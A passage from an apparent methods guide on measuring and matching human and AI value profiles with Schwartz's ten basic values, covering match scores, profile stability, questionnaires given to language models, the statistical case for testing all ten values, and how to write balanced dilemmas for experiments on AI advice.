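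| Power | 2.47 | 2.38 | +0.09 |

A correlation measures whether the two profiles rise and fall together. If a and b are the user's and the AI's scores for a value, each measured from the average of its own profile, then

correlation = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

where Σ means adding up over the ten values. Here the result is 5.11 / √(6.06 × 5.44) = .89, close to the maximum of 1.

Distance measures how far apart the scores are. Squaring the ten differences, adding them and taking the square root gives √1.27 = 1.13. Identical profiles would have a distance of 0. Researchers need to centre the ratings before calculating a distance. Maya's and Tom's original ratings are 3.46 apart, but their centred ratings are 0 apart. Centring doesn't change a correlation, because the correlation formula already subtracts each profile's average.

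The third score is whether both profiles have the same top value. The user's is security and the AI's is benevolence, so they don't match on this score, despite the correlation of .89.

Correlation and distance can also give conflicting results. Suppose a second AI has the user's profile, but with every score moved halfway towards the average. It ranks the values in the same order as the user, but its preferences are milder.

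| AI | Correlation with user | Distance from user | Same top value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 56 countries | .89 | 1.13 | No |
| Weaker copy of the user | 1.00 | 1.23 | Yes |

The second AI matches better by correlation and top value, but worse by distance. Correlation doesn't reflect how strongly an AI favours its top values, whereas distance is larger when one preference is mild and the other is strong. If an AI has to recommend one of two options, the order of its values probably matters more than their strength. Distance is more useful if the study is about how hard the AI pushes its advice.

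Agreement on the top value is easy to explain to participants, but a very small difference in scores can decide it. The user in the example puts security above benevolence by only 0.04. Ties are also likely with the PVQ-21, where the average of two whole-number ratings from 1 to 6 has only eleven possible results. For a study that builds an AI from a participant's full profile, it is safer to choose a score that uses all ten values, and to do so before collecting data. When each dilemma sets one value against another, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, the participant's scores on those two values are enough.

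### The usual ranking

Most people's profiles have much in common. Schwartz and Bardi averaged SVS ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries. Benevolence had the highest average, 4.72, followed by self-direction and universalism (both 4.42), security (4.38), conformity (4.19), achievement (3.85), hedonism (3.73), stimulation (3.08), tradition (2.85) and power (2.35). Teachers in 56 countries and students in 54 gave similar rankings, with benevolence first and power last in both groups.

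The order also holds within most countries, and 83% of all the samples correlated at least .80 with the average. The main exceptions were samples of black Africans, who ranked conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Student samples in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. In a few samples, including those from Fiji, Nigeria and Uganda, respondents' answers didn't separate several of the ten values. Schwartz and Bardi think unreliable answers partly explain the poor fit there.

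Schwartz and Bardi propose that the ranking reflects what groups need to survive. Families and other close groups depend on cooperation, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Universalism matters most when people deal with strangers, which may be why it ranks a little lower. This explanation is plausible, but their data don't test it.

Because of this shared ranking, an AI that expresses benevolence will match most participants and one that expresses power will match few, which makes experiments on value match hard to interpret. If participants prefer the benevolent AI, they may like it because it shares their values or simply because nearly everyone approves of kindness. Language models also tend to match most people by default. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models and found that they generally favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition,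 power and achievement.

One solution is to subtract the usual profile before comparing. In Schwartz and Bardi's data, the profiles of the Singapore teachers and a group of American students have a moderate correlation of .47. Subtracting the worldwide teacher average from the first profile and the worldwide student average from the second changes the correlation to −.16, which shows that the apparent similarity came entirely from priorities that most people share.

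Subtracting the average also changes what stands out in a single profile. The American students ranked benevolence first but rated it only 0.11 above the worldwide student average. They were more distinctive in rating hedonism 0.70 and achievement 0.52 above that average. The Singapore teachers ranked tradition only seventh but rated it 0.56 above the average for teachers.

These are group averages, and individuals within a country differ far more than the averages do. A researcher can't assume that a participant puts benevolence first just because it comes first on average.

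### How stable a profile is

Value profiles are moderately to highly stable over a few weeks. When Israeli students repeated the PVQ after two weeks, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from .66 for self-direction to .88 for security. For German students after six weeks, the correlations ranged from .62 for benevolence to .82 for achievement. Some of the change in scores is measurement error, so these figures probably understate how stable the values themselves are.

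Profiles change more over the years. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed a group of German peace activists and a representative German sample, and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists possible causes that Schwartz proposed, including wars and economic crises, physical decline, and events such as marriage or retirement.

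Differences between age groups are weaker evidence of change. In an Italian sample of 5,867 people, age correlated −.35 with hedonism and .26 with tradition. But older Italians also grew up in a different period, and a single survey can't separate the effects of ageing and generation.

*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that the values a person considers highly important are much more stable than those they consider less important. Personality traits don't show this pattern. A match on a participant's most important values may therefore last longer than a match on the rest of the profile.

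Some values also appear to vary with the seasons. Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026), in *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, analysed SVS answers that 31,981 people in the United States gave on a research website between 2007 and 2020. They combined the years into one typical 52-week year, averaged the centred scores for each week, and tested whether the averages followed a curve with one or two peaks.

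Nine of the ten values fitted a two-peak curve in the first analysis. The researchers repeated the analysis 14 times, leaving out a different calendar year each time, to check that no single unusual year had created a false cycle. They also tried other ways of analysing the data. Only conformity, power, achievement and benevolence passed all these checks. According to a Russian news summary, АиФ's *Сезон решает. Ученые выяснили, когда людям больше всего хочется власти*, conformity was highest in February and March, power and achievement peaked in January and July, and benevolence peaked in April and October.

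The finding for conformity is the most convincing, because the researchers predicted it from an earlier study of moral values. They made the same prediction for security and tradition, which failed the checks, and made no prediction for the other three values that passed. The cycles are also small for any one person. For the four values that passed, the two-peak curve accounted for only 13% to 19% of the variation among weekly averages, even though averaging over hundreds of people had already removed most of the differences between individuals.

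Different people answered each week, so the study doesn't establish that anyone's values changed. The website may have attracted different visitors in January and July. Researchers experimenting on AI should therefore run all the conditions at the same time of year. They should also measure participants' profiles before the participants use the AI, since chatting with an AI can shift people's priorities.

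### When a language model fills in the questionnaire

Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaire and centre its answers in the same way, but a model's score is harder to interpret than a person's.

The published questionnaires were probably in the model's training data, so its answers may repeat familiar text. Models are also sensitive to the order of the answer options. Han and colleagues had models rate replies to real questions instead of questionnaire portraits. To account for option order, they averaged over six prompts, three of which listed the options in reverse.

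The items also make it fairly obvious which value they measure. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that a neural network can recover the value dimensions from the wording of PVQ-RR items about as well as they can be recovered from human responses. A model that recognises an item about power could consistently give the answer that its training has made acceptable, without favouring that answer in ordinary conversations.

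Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether this happens. They gave eight openly available models the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21. They also gave them 104 real questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columns and an online forum, each with five possible replies. Earlier ratings by 681 people had established which values each reply was associated with. The researchers then ranked the ten values for each model using the probabilities it assigned to the replies.

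The two questionnaires agreed well, with an average rank correlation of .74, but they agreed much less with the ranking based on replies (.31 for the PVQ-40 and .28 for the PVQ-21). Among people, questionnaire profiles did help predict which replies a person identified with, so the low correlations in models can't be explained only by the questionnaires and replies measuring unrelated things. However, another model had written the replies, so the test compares the probabilities a model assigns to five fixed texts. The model's own free answers might express different values.

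The choice of match score also matters. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the value ranking from the PVQ-21 questionnaire and the ranking from the model's replies had a correlation of only .36. On a score that gives most weight to the top-ranked values, the same two rankings reached .97 out of 1. Reporting only one of these numbers would make the questionnaire look like either a poor or an almost perfect description of the model.

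*STONIC* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, based on 35 model configurations and 5,144 situations. Each model responds to the situations in three formats: rating a statement, choosing between options whose order the researchers switch, and answering freely. The researchers first check that each format gives reliable results, then whether the results carry over between formats on the same situations. They combine the formats into a single value profile only if the results carry over.

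## Why use ten values instead of one conservative–open contrast?

The simplest experiment on AI values compares a conservative AI with an open one. It needs only two versions of the materials, but it covers only one axis of Schwartz's circle, and researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about values in general. Using all ten values gives better support for such a conclusion, although the improvement is smaller than the change from one contrast to ten values suggests. It also makes the results for each value less precise.

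### A study that switched to ten values

In *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) asked whether people depend more on an AI that shares their values, and whether this effect is as strong as it is between people. They used a single conservative–open contrast in one experiment and switched to ten values in a later one.

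The first experiment had 145 participants aged 18 to 27. About half read statements on social issues by two AI agents, one conservative and one open, and the rest read statements by two people. Participants judged which one was closer to their own views. They then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated how willing they would be to ask each one for advice, and chose whose advice they would adopt.

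Participants were more willing to ask the agent they had judged more similar. The average difference between their two ratings was 0.79 standard deviations for both AI and human agents. A second measure, which combined the choice of advice with how certain the participant was about it, gave 0.85 for AI agents and 0.92 for human ones. Neither measure differed significantly between AI and human agents, but this is weak evidence that the effects are equal. For willingness to ask, the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

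Another weakness is that participants decided for themselves which agent was more similar, so someone who liked an agent for a different reason, such as clearer writing, may have judged it more similar.

The second experiment removed that problem. Its 116 participants first completed a Chinese version of the PVQ-21. Each then saw two radar charts, which plot the ten values as spokes. One chart showed the participant's own profile beside that of an agent with similar values, and the other showed it beside that of an agent with different values. Half the participants believed the agents were AIs and half that they were people. The dilemmas came from the same three fields, but each field now had one that called for a factual judgement and one that called for a value judgement.

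Li and Xu explained that they switched to Schwartz's ten values to "enhance generalizability," because the first experiment was limited to the conservative–open dimension.

Participants again preferred the agent with the similar profile. The effect on willingness to ask was 0.92 standard deviations for AI and 1.00 for people, and the effect on the choice of advice was 1.63 for AI and 1.60 for people. Similarity mattered less for AI than for people in value judgements (p = .012 for asking and .015 for adopting), but about equally in factual judgements. This difference between value and factual judgements was statistically clear for adopting advice (p = .006) but borderline for asking (p = .053). Li and Xu suggest that value judgements remind people that an AI has no real values of its own, but they don't report measuring whether participants thought this.

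The effect on adopting an AI's advice nearly doubled between the experiments, from 0.85 to 1.63. Any of three changes could have produced the larger effect. Li and Xu switched to the ten values, introduced the two kinds of judgement, and set the degree of similarity themselves instead of leaving participants to judge it.

The charts also presented all ten values together, so the experiment tested the match between whole profiles and can't show whether a match on power matters as much as a match on universalism. Participants may also have avoided the less similar agent simply because it ranked the values in an unusual order.

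Li and Xu's study therefore illustrates the switch to ten values but doesn't test whether the switch helps. The case for switching depends on the structure of the values and on the statistics of generalising from a few of them.

### Two opposed AIs with the same score

Suppose a researcher describes two AIs by rating the importance of each value to them from 1 to 6.

| Value | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
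| Self-direction | 5 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 3 |
| Hedonism | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 |
| Conformity | 3 | 3 |
| Tradition | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 6 | 1 |
| Benevolence | 5 | 2 |
| Achievement | 2 | 5 |
| Power | 1 | 6 |

AI A and AI B both average 4 on the openness values (self-direction and stimulation) and 3 on the conservation values (security, conformity and tradition). Each therefore scores +1 on a conservative–open contrast, and an experimenter who measured only that contrast would treat them as the same. On the other axis, the average for self-transcendence minus the average for self-enhancement is +4 for AI A and −4 for AI B. Their full profiles correlate at −.52.

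The two might give a factory manager the same advice about trying a new production method, but they would probably disagree about whether to keep dumping waste in a river to undercut a competitor. A participant who cares about the river has good reason to trust one more than the other, and the conservative–open contrast doesn't capture that reason.

Real profiles are seldom this simple. Universalism is next to self-direction on the circle, and power is next to security, so an AI that prioritizes universalism will tend to look somewhat open and one that prioritizes power somewhat conservative. If the ten values are evenly spaced and profiles follow the wave shape described earlier, a profile that peaks at universalism scores 46% as high on the contrast as the most open profile of the same strength. Participants who trust the "open" AI may therefore be responding to its tolerance or concern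 for nature, which the experimenter will report as an effect of openness.

Testing only the conservative–open contrast can miss an effect entirely. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had AI agents write programs to play the game 2048. A statement of self-enhancement values led to much better programs than one of self-transcendence values, while scores under openness and conservation values did not detectably differ. Across all six of the study's tasks, however, the conservative–open contrast mattered more than the contrast between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

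### Political camps

"Conservative" and "open" are also political words. A participant may prefer an open AI because it expresses their own wish for novelty and independence, or because it sounds like someone who votes the way they do. Liu and Moore (2025) found that people's trust in an AI and their view of its fairness depended partly on whether its use fitted their political and moral beliefs. A political reading of the materials could therefore affect the outcomes that experiments on value match measure.

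The best evidence on how the ten values relate to political camps comes from voting. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) analysed 20,464 voters in the 2014 European Social Survey, using political scientists' ratings of the party each person had voted for. One rating placed the party's economic policy from left to right. The other placed its position on cultural issues from green, alternative and liberal to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist.

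Universalism was the value most closely related to vote choice. On a general left–right rating, each additional point of universalism went with a vote for a party 0.27 standard deviations further left. Tradition was next, at 0.12 to the right, followed by security, power and conformity. All ten values together accounted for only 8% of the variation in parties' cultural positions and 4% in their economic positions, so they don't reliably predict a person's vote. The values accounted for 13% of the variation in cultural position among people with a college degree and 5% among everyone else, so politics may be a larger confound in an experiment with mostly educated participants.

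The cultural divide in European politics doesn't match Schwartz's first axis, which runs from conservation to openness. People who prize the conservation values lean traditional, but those who prize universalism, a value on the second axis, lean liberal. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen found that self-direction, an openness value, also went with liberal voting when they examined it alone, but the link disappeared once they included the other values. They attribute this to universalism, which is next to self-direction on Schwartz's circle.

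If an experimenter uses statements on immigration or same-sex marriage to represent a conservative AI and an open one, participants will probably read them as a contrast between conservation and universalism. The statements then differ on both of Schwartz's axes, though the experiment appears to test only one. Li and Xu's first experiment used statements on social issues and may have this problem, though Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen warn against applying their European results to other regions.

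Using ten values lets an experiment test whether people trust an AI more because it shares their political camp, which a single conservative–open contrast can't do. Politics is still present, since the ten values add universalism, the most political of them. But benevolence, self-direction and achievement added nothing to the prediction of left–right voting once the other values were in the analysis. If shared politics explains the trust, a match on universalism or tradition should matter a good deal and a match on benevolence or achievement should matter little. If all of these matches matter about equally, politics is unlikely to be the main reason.

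### Values as a sample

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with words, faces and other experimental materials for half a century. In a 1973 paper on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, Herbert Clark argued that the words in an experiment are a sample of the words the researcher could have used. A memory researcher who tests people on one list wants to draw conclusions about other lists too. The usual analysis averages each participant's score over the list and then accounts only for variation between participants. It can show that the result would probably hold for new people, but not that it would hold for new words.

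Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). In one of their examples, researchers measure racial attitudes with photographs of particular Black and white people, then interpret responses to the photographs as responses to the two groups.

A study of courtroom witnesses shows how much this can matter. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes earlier research in which some researchers found children less believable than adults, some found them more believable, and some found no difference. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading the same testimony. Wells and two colleagues instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and showed each film to seven mock jurors. Believability varied far more among witnesses of the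 same age than between age groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more believable than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier researchers had mostly been comparing two individuals.

Wells and Windschitl argue that the real sample size in such a design is one, however many jurors take part. They add that, besides limiting generalisation, using one witness in each group prevents the researcher from separating the effect of age from that of the witness's voice or confidence. Similarly, an experiment with one conservative AI and one open AI cannot separate the effect of sharing values from the effect of these particular values, including their political associations.

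The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that sharing a value with an AI increases trust, but by a different amount for each value. Let t be the standard deviation of these effects across values, and s the standard deviation of the effect across participants. If an experiment tests k values with n participants in total, the variance of its estimate of the average effect is about

t²/k + s²/n

The first term is the uncertainty from testing only some values, and the second is the uncertainty from testing only some people. The standard error is the square root of their sum. The table gives the standard error for t = 0.2 and s = 1, counting a conservative–open contrast as one value effect.

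| Value effects tested (k) | 100 participants | 400 participants | 4,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With only one value, the standard error stays at 0.20 or above no matter how many people take part, because the first term of its formula does not include n, the number of participants. Ten values and 100 participants give a better estimate of the average effect than one value and 4,000 participants.

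A researcher who tests one value won't see this uncertainty in the results. With 400 participants, the usual analysis gives a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10. That interval is correct for the value tested, but it contains the average effect across values only about 37% of the time. With 4,000 participants, the interval is narrower and contains the average only about 12% of the time.

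*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) makes the same point about statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. It shows that when the number of stimuli is small and fixed, power levels off as participants are added, sometimes well below 100%. Many researchers assume that enough participants will bring it close to 100%. The paper cites a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

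Writing more texts about the same value doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the effects of different texts about one value also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an experimenter with 400 participants used ten texts about tradition, the standard error for the average effect across values would be 0.22. With one text for each of the ten values, it would be 0.10.

All of these figures depend on t, and 0.2 is only an assumption. If t were 0.05 and there were 400 participants, moving from one value to ten would reduce the standard error only from 0.07 to 0.05, which might not be worth the extra work. Li and Xu's experiments can't be used to estimate t, because the first tested one contrast and the second presented the ten values together. A researcher has to test several values separately to find out how much their effects differ.

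### Objections to the sampling argument

The formula treats the tested values as a random sample, but Schwartz chose his ten to cover the whole range of human values. Psychologists who study language have raised a similar objection to Clark. According to Schuurman (2011), Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues replied that researchers in practice select and match their words carefully, and that with good matching the ordinary analysis of participants is enough.

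The objection partly strengthens the case for using ten values. If a researcher wants to know the average effect across these ten values and tests all of them, no untested values remain to add uncertainty. The first term of the formula disappears, and the standard error with 400 participants falls from 0.08 to 0.05. The result then applies only to Schwartz's list. Extending it to human values in general depends on the evidence that the list leaves little out, which the experiment's own data cannot replace.

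The objection is a bigger problem for experiments that use one contrast. Researchers may choose conservative and open values because they expect people to react strongly to them. If the effect for that contrast is one standard deviation (0.2) above the average, the experiment will overestimate the average by that amount, and the formula doesn't account for this bias.

Another difficulty is that neighbouring values are related. If people respond to conformity much as they respond to tradition, testing both adds less information than testing two unrelated values. Ten values may then provide only as much information as four or five independent ones.

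How much information is lost depends on where the chosen values lie on the circle. If the values' effects rose and fell around it in a perfect wave, neighbours such as security, conformity and tradition would have similar effects. If the wave peaked at the middle of these three, their average would exceed the average of all ten values by 87% of the peak's height above that average. Four values a quarter-turn apart would give the true average exactly, because their deviations from it would cancel. They would also be enough to work out the wave's height and position, which would make the other six unnecessary.

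This is the strongest argument for stopping at two axes, but it fails to the extent that effects depart from the wave, and some evidence suggests they do. The correlations in Schwartz's study of Israeli teachers fitted a wave only roughly. In the European voting data, universalism was strongly related to vote choice, while benevolence, its neighbour, had no independent link once Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen controlled for the other values. Both results concern people's attitudes and votes, so they don't show whether the effects of an AI's values follow a wave. An experiment with only four values would be a weak test of that.

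### One axis, two axes or all ten

More values also mean fewer participants for each. The table divides 400 participants equally among the effects in each design, with each person contributing to one. The last column gives the highest possible power to detect the average effect, however many participants there are, if the researcher treats the values as a sample. It assumes that effects average 0.2 and vary between values by 0.2.

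| Design | Participants per effect | Standard error of each effect | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 400 | 0.05 | No valid test |
| Two axes, one contrast each | 200 | 0.07 | 9% |
| Four higher-order values, tested separately | 100 | 0.10 | 29% |
| All ten values, tested separately | 40 | 0.16 | 80% |

A single conservative–open contrast produces only one effect, which can't show how much effects vary, so there is no valid way to test the average effect. Two effects give such a poor estimate of that variation that even a huge experiment would usually fail to detect the average effect.

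Using ten values makes the estimate for each one less precise, as the third column shows. With 40 participants per value, the 95% confidence interval for a single value is about ±0.31, which is wider than most effects a researcher would hope to find. The standard error of a difference between two values is 0.22. Testing the ten values separately gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive when none of the effects is real. An experiment of this size can therefore estimate the average effect across values reasonably well, but it can't rank the ten. Showing that people care about a match on security but not on conformity would take many more participants. Estimating each value as precisely as the one-axis design estimates its single contrast would take 4,000.

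Researchers can reduce this loss of precision by having each participant respond to several values. If each of the 400 people sees materials for four of the ten values, each value gets 160 responses and its standard error falls by half, to 0.08. Judd and colleagues recommend a similar design when responses are tiring, in which different groups of participants see different sets of materials. *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* (Clifford, Leeper and Rainey, 2024) proposes a related method for opinion research. The researcher runs the same experiment on many topics at once and fits a model that estimates the average effect and how much it varies. The model also moves extreme estimates for single topics towards the average, which makes chance results less misleading. The method would work the same way with values in place of topics.

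The number of values to use depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who wants to know whether people trust an adventurous AI more than a cautious one needs only the conservative–open axis, and adding other values would waste participants. Testing whether people prefer an AI that shares their values, whatever those are, requires at least both axes. Park and colleagues used eight dilemmas, four on each axis, and needed fewer participants because each person responded to all eight. The dilemmas covered six of the ten values, leaving out stimulation, hedonism, power and tradition. Achievement was the only self-enhancement value, so the results may not hold for an AI that favours gaining wealth or controlling people.

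Using all ten values is worth the extra effort when the conclusion is about values in general and participants can respond to several of them. It is also better when a researcher suspects that one value, such as universalism, causes a result.

### Populations, tasks and AI systems

Adding values broadens only the range of values an experiment covers. Li and Xu's second experiment covered ten values instead of one contrast, but its participants were still aged 18 to 28, about two thirds were women, and none were practitioners in finance, healthcare or human resources.

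The same value can also have opposite associations in different populations. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen found that people who prized tradition, conformity and security tended to vote for the economic right in Western Europe but for the economic left in post-communist countries, perhaps because tradition there includes a past with a larger welfare state. A researcher who measured all ten values in only one Western European country would not see this reversal.

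The type of task also affects the result. Li and Xu used the same profiles for factual and value dilemmas, and similarity to an AI mattered less than similarity to a person only in the value dilemmas. If they had used only factual dilemmas, they would have concluded that people treat AIs and other people alike. Their participants imagined the agents instead of using a real AI system, so the results may change when people can see whether the advice is good.

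Tasks, populations and AI systems each add another term to the formula. Suppose the effect varies as much between tasks as between values, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten values, 400 participants and one task, the average across values and tasks then has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.08 when the task makes no difference. Adding two more tasks would reduce the standard error from 0.22 to 0.14. Once an experiment covers all ten values, adding a second task or AI system will often improve it more than dividing the values more finely.

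## How are the ten values turned into experimental materials?

To turn the ten values into experimental materials, researchers decide how many values to use, pair them, choose a format, write matched versions, test these on readers, and then revise the ones that readers misunderstand. Matching is the hardest part because two texts meant to differ only in the value they express usually also differ in topic, tone or persuasiveness, and people or language models may respond to those differences instead.

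### Choosing the values and pairs

Experiments have used Schwartz's values at three levels of detail. Liang and colleagues wrote one text for each of the four higher-order values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models rank all ten values. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) used three of the nineteen narrower values, with a short story written for each.

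Experimenters next decide how far apart on the circle the paired values should be. If the ten values are evenly spaced, their 45 pairs include ten pairs of neighbours 36 degrees apart, ten pairs at each of 72, 108 and 144 degrees, and five pairs of direct opposites. Choosing between opposites forces a trade-off that reveals a person's priority, while a pair of neighbours tests whether readers can tell two similar values apart. Values about 90 degrees apart are roughly unrelated, so they can serve as a comparison for either kind of pair.

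Zhang and colleagues derived their twelve pairs from the two axes. Crossing power and achievement with universalism and benevolence gave four pairs. On the other axis, they counted hedonism as an openness value, which would have given nine pairs, but they dropped hedonism against security because they judged that hedonism mainly conflicts with conformity and tradition. This choice is partly a convention, since hedonism and security are 108 degrees apart on the evenly spaced circle, the same as self-direction and conformity, which they kept as a pair.

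Few everyday dilemmas set opposing values against each other. Park and colleagues had two language models label the value behind each option in 200 everyday dilemmas. One model placed the options at opposite ends of one of Schwartz's axes in 57 dilemmas, and the other did so in 49. Among the rest, the most common conflict was between benevolence and security, such as when caring for one person would threaten a family's stability. Only 18 dilemmas met all the team's requirements. Both models had to choose the same opposing pair, rate the fit as high, and rate the situation as ordinary and open to reasonable disagreement. Experiments that use only opposing pairs are easier to interpret, but they leave out most of the dilemmas people face.

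### How distance affects an argument

The distance between two values also affects how convincingly one can be used to argue for the other. *Social values as arguments* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2014) tested this in four experiments. In the first, 60 British psychology students read short reports of research that had supposedly found that encouraging one value promotes another. The reports had almost the same wording, and only the second value changed.

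| Type of reason | For creativity | For helpfulness | For self-discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Curiosity | Friendship | Politeness |
| Unrelated | Influence over others | Freedom | Broadmindedness |
| Opposing | Order in society | Success | Enjoying life |

Each student read one argument of each type, and each argument encouraged a different value. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average persuasiveness was 6.48 for similar reasons, 6.02 for unrelated ones and 5.75 for opposing ones. Similar reasons were significantly more persuasive than the others, but unrelated and opposing reasons did not differ significantly.

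Each similar pair falls within one of Schwartz's ten values. Self-discipline and politeness, for instance, both express conformity. On the evenly spaced circle, the values in every opposing pair are 180 degrees apart, while those in the unrelated pairs are anywhere from 72 to 144 degrees apart. Recording the angle for each pair is therefore more informative than sorting the pairs into three groups.

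In their second experiment, Maio and colleagues had a computer draw random pairs from 24 values and write sentences such as "Obedience promotes Success". Fifty students rated 20 sentences each, and the researchers measured the angle between each sentence's two values on a published map. Students agreed more with sentences that linked closer values, mostly because they found those sentences more plausible. The effect was stronger among students who enjoy thinking hard, so it doesn't seem to come from careless reading.

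The remaining experiments provide weaker support. Among 100 students in India, closeness had no overall effect on agreement, though it had a small effect among those who enjoy thinking hard. In the fourth experiment, 82 British students read a party's policy statement that promised social justice through either broadmindedness or greater wealth. The broadmindedness version was more persuasive (5.99 against 5.13), but each condition used only one text, so the result may depend on people's views about wealth rather than on distance.

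If an experimenter has an AI advisor defend a choice by citing an opposing value, the advice will therefore probably sound less plausible, at least to British students.

### Choosing a format

The same value can appear in several formats, each with its own typical problem.

| Format | What the person or model reads | Suitable use | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | One line stating the value's goal | Instructions for people or models who label texts | Too abstract to show how someone would act |
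| Portrait | A description of someone who holds the value | Describing an AI's value profile | Readers may simply like or dislike the character |
| Dilemma | A situation with two options | Making people choose between values | Details of the story bring in other values |
| Argument | A reason for one option | Separating a choice from the reason for it | Some reasons are weaker than others |
| Value statement | Instructions in a model's prompt | Changing a model's behaviour without training | Practical advice gets mixed in |
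| Training text | Many examples for and against a value | Changing a model's parameters | One topic keeps appearing with the value |

Researchers can write dilemmas themselves or take them from real life. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used requests for advice posted on Reddit. They wanted three dilemmas on different subjects that all set personal interests against obligations to others. They kept posts of 200 to 600 words, had a language model shortlist 30, and narrowed these to 12, then 6, then 3 in rounds of discussion. The final posts were about a job, a family and moving out. Each participant read all three, and the researchers varied the order so that every dilemma appeared at every stage of the study.

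Real posts are believable but contain several values at once. In one post, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation, and his mother wants peace at home. This post suits Rahman and colleagues' broad contrast between personal and social focus, but it wouldn't work as a test of self-direction against conformity, because a participant might side with the mother out of benevolence.

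Zhang and colleagues wrote their own scenarios, which gave them more control. They set each of their twelve pairs in public life, at work and in personal relationships, so no value was tied to one kind of situation. A language model then filled in the details to make several versions of each scenario.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants one dilemma from each axis for a study of AI advice. Park and colleagues' final dilemmas left out stimulation, tradition and power, so useful additions would be tradition against stimulation and universalism against power. A first draft of the tradition dilemma might be:

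> Should I sit through another dull lantern festival to please my grandmother, or join my best friend for the sailing trip of a lifetime?

"Dull" and "of a lifetime" tell readers which option is better. Pleasing a grandmother is a matter of conformity or benevolence more than tradition, and going with a best friend adds benevolence to the other side. The draft also gives an advisor no way to defend the festival as exciting or the sailing trip as traditional. A repaired version is:

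> Every midwinter I go to a lantern festival that my family has kept for generations. This year I could go on a sailing trip instead. I have never sailed, but my ancestors were sailors. The festival will include a night climb I have never done. The costs are similar, and nobody minds which I choose. Should I go sailing or to the festival?

The two options cost about the same, so money isn't a reason to prefer either. Nobody minds which one the person picks, so the person can't choose the festival just to avoid upsetting relatives. The sailor ancestors and the night climb connect each option with the value behind the other option.

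The universalism dilemma needs the same two-way connections:

> I have two job offers with the same salary and hours. One is running a factory with 300 staff, where I'd decide how it treats its waste. The other is running a ten-person charity that protects rivers and has a seat on the government panel that sets rules for factories. I'm qualified for both. Which should I accept?

An advisor can now defend either option with either value.

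| Option | Argument from tradition | Argument from stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Festival | Your family has kept this festival for generations. Going this year carries on a custom that they handed down to you. | You have never done the night climb. Going this year gives you a new challenge and a night full of surprises. |
| Sailing | Your ancestors made their living as sailors. Going on this trip carries on a custom that they handed down to you. | You have never sailed a boat before. Going on this trip gives you a new challenge and days full of surprises. |

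| Option | Argument from universalism | Argument from power |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | You would spend all your working days safeguarding rivers. The job lets you protect nature and people you will never meet. | You would sit on the panel that makes the rules. The job gives you authority and control over how factories run. |
| Factory | You would decide how the factory treats its waste. The job lets you protect nature and people you will never meet. | You would be in charge of 300 people. The job gives you authority and control over how a large site runs. |

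All eight replies have 21 words, and arguments from the same value use nearly the same second sentence. Half of the replies are crossed, meaning they defend an option with the value that would normally favour the other one. Crossed replies are the hardest to write. A draft such as "Go sailing, because traditions have to change with the times" mentions tradition but argues against it. The version in the table argues from tradition but is still the weakest of the eight, because the person never learned to sail from those ancestors. If pilot readers find it implausible, the researcher could change the dilemma so that a grandfather used to take the family sailing.

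### What to keep equal

Length and layout are easy to match. Liang and colleagues wrote four value statements of 133 to 137 words, each with three bullet points. Matching tone takes more care, because a firm reply can seem more trustworthy than a hesitant one whatever value it expresses. A language model rated the decisiveness of Park and colleagues' final replies from 1 to 5. Crossed replies averaged 4.69 and the others 4.94.

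Texts written for and against a value can differ in topic as well. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, needed such texts to find out how a language model represents each value internally. When they simply asked GPT-4o for them, the texts for security were often about digital and financial matters, unlike the texts against it. Only 3 of the 25 most frequent words in each set appeared in both. A program trained on these texts could learn to detect computing and finance instead of security.

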